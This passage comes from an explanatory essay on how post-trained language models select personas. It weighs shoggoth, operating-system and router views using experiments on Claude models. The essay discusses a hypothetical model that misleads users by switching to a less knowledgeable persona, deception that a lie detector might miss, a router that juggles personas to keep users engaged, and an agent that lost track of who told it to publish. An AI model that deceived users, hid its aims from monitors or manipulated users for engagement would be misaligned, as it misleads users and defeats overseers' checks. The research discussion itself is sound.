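The main evidence against a strong shoggoth view is that post-trained models behave much like base models outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a file for storing code and notes, and completed the file. If a hidden agent normally played the Assistant, we might expect some sign of its aims in outputs where the Assistant is absent. There is none in this output, the Python script, or the stories about map-makers.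 This is only weak evidence, though, because an agent with hidden aims would not necessarily reveal them in a fragment of code.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a pure simulator, because the Assistant's preferences affected how the model continued a user's words. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that said a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Sonnet likes and one that it strongly dislikes, and that stopped just before the result. Sonnet continued the message with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, the post-trained model generally favoured the preferred outcome, while its base version gave each side about an even chance.

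The shoggoth view could explain this if the model had adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own. Supporters of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, which would also explain why Opus 5's invented users say "genuinely". One commenter took the coin flips as evidence that training had given the model an authorial voice. Leakage suggests that changing the speaker doesn't fully turn the Assistant off. Similarly, a bilingual person may say the right word in the other language's accent, which shows that choosing one language doesn't fully suppress the other.

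In support of the operating-system view, Marks and colleagues think training will tend to reuse the characters a model can already simulate, because this is a simple way to produce the desired answers. However, programs that learned chess and Go entirely from reinforcement learning pursue goals without having learned any human characters, so goals can develop without personas. More post-training might therefore make the operating-system view less accurate. The researchers say their observations don't provide much evidence either way.

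### The router view

On the router view, which is intermediate, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep users engaged. It could maintain several personas and switch between them whenever it estimated that the user was probably bored. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it.

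They assume that such a router would be much less sophisticated than the personas and might work badly in situations unlike those in its training. They also assume that it always selects some persona. The reply to "{prompt}" is hard to reconcile with that second assumption, unless the unseen author of a Python script counts as a persona.

One example involves a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice who conceals the results, or it could normally simulate Alice but switch to Bob whenever a question mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the reply misleads the user even though no character has lied, because Bob doesn't know the results.

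A follow-up question could help distinguish the two. If a user asked about the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 Olympics in the same message, a dishonest Alice could describe the World Cup and deny knowing about the Olympics. Bob would know about neither. A router that switched personas mid-reply could still produce the same answer as a dishonest Alice, so researchers would also need to look at the activations. One commenter proposed training a detector on ordinary lies by the Assistant and checking whether it also responds to such persona swaps. If it didn't, developers could miss deception that comes from the choice of persona.

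Of the three views, the router view is most like a language-control system. It separates the selector from the modes, so the selector could fail while every persona stayed intact. But a router could also work without suppression, by recognising a cue and giving more support to one persona, as the competition account proposes. The operating-system view is closer to the inference account, since the model continues with whichever character its context makes likely. A shoggoth would be more like the bilingual speaker, who has reasons for choosing a language, than like the processes that carry out the choice.

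Direct evidence for a router is scarce. Researchers can easily train a model to change persona in response to a marker, which shows that models can learn such a rule but not that ordinary training produces one. According to *Where is the Mind?*, the literature suggests that some personas, such as the Assistant and the "evil" persona, have dedicated mechanisms, but a mechanism that produces a persona may not be what selects it. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found a few features only in post-trained models, fewer than 1% of the features in one study. Some of these features respond to the turn markers, so post-training creates some new mechanisms for recognising speakers, but nobody has shown that these also select personas.

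Critics doubt that the categories are as separate as they sound. One commenter asked why there should be nothing between simple routers and sophisticated shoggoths. The researchers replied that they had meant to describe points on a spectrum. Another commenter thought that the distinction between the Assistant and the model would break down as reinforcement learning increased.

A third commenter asked how to classify a model that has to choose among overlapping sets of instructions. If this choice is part of the persona, like a professional's sense of which role to take, mistakes should look like bad judgement. If a separate procedure makes the choice, the model should drop rules even while its character stays coherent. Dwyer's agent looks more like the second case. It remained friendly and competent and found the right typos, but it lost track of who had told it to publish them.
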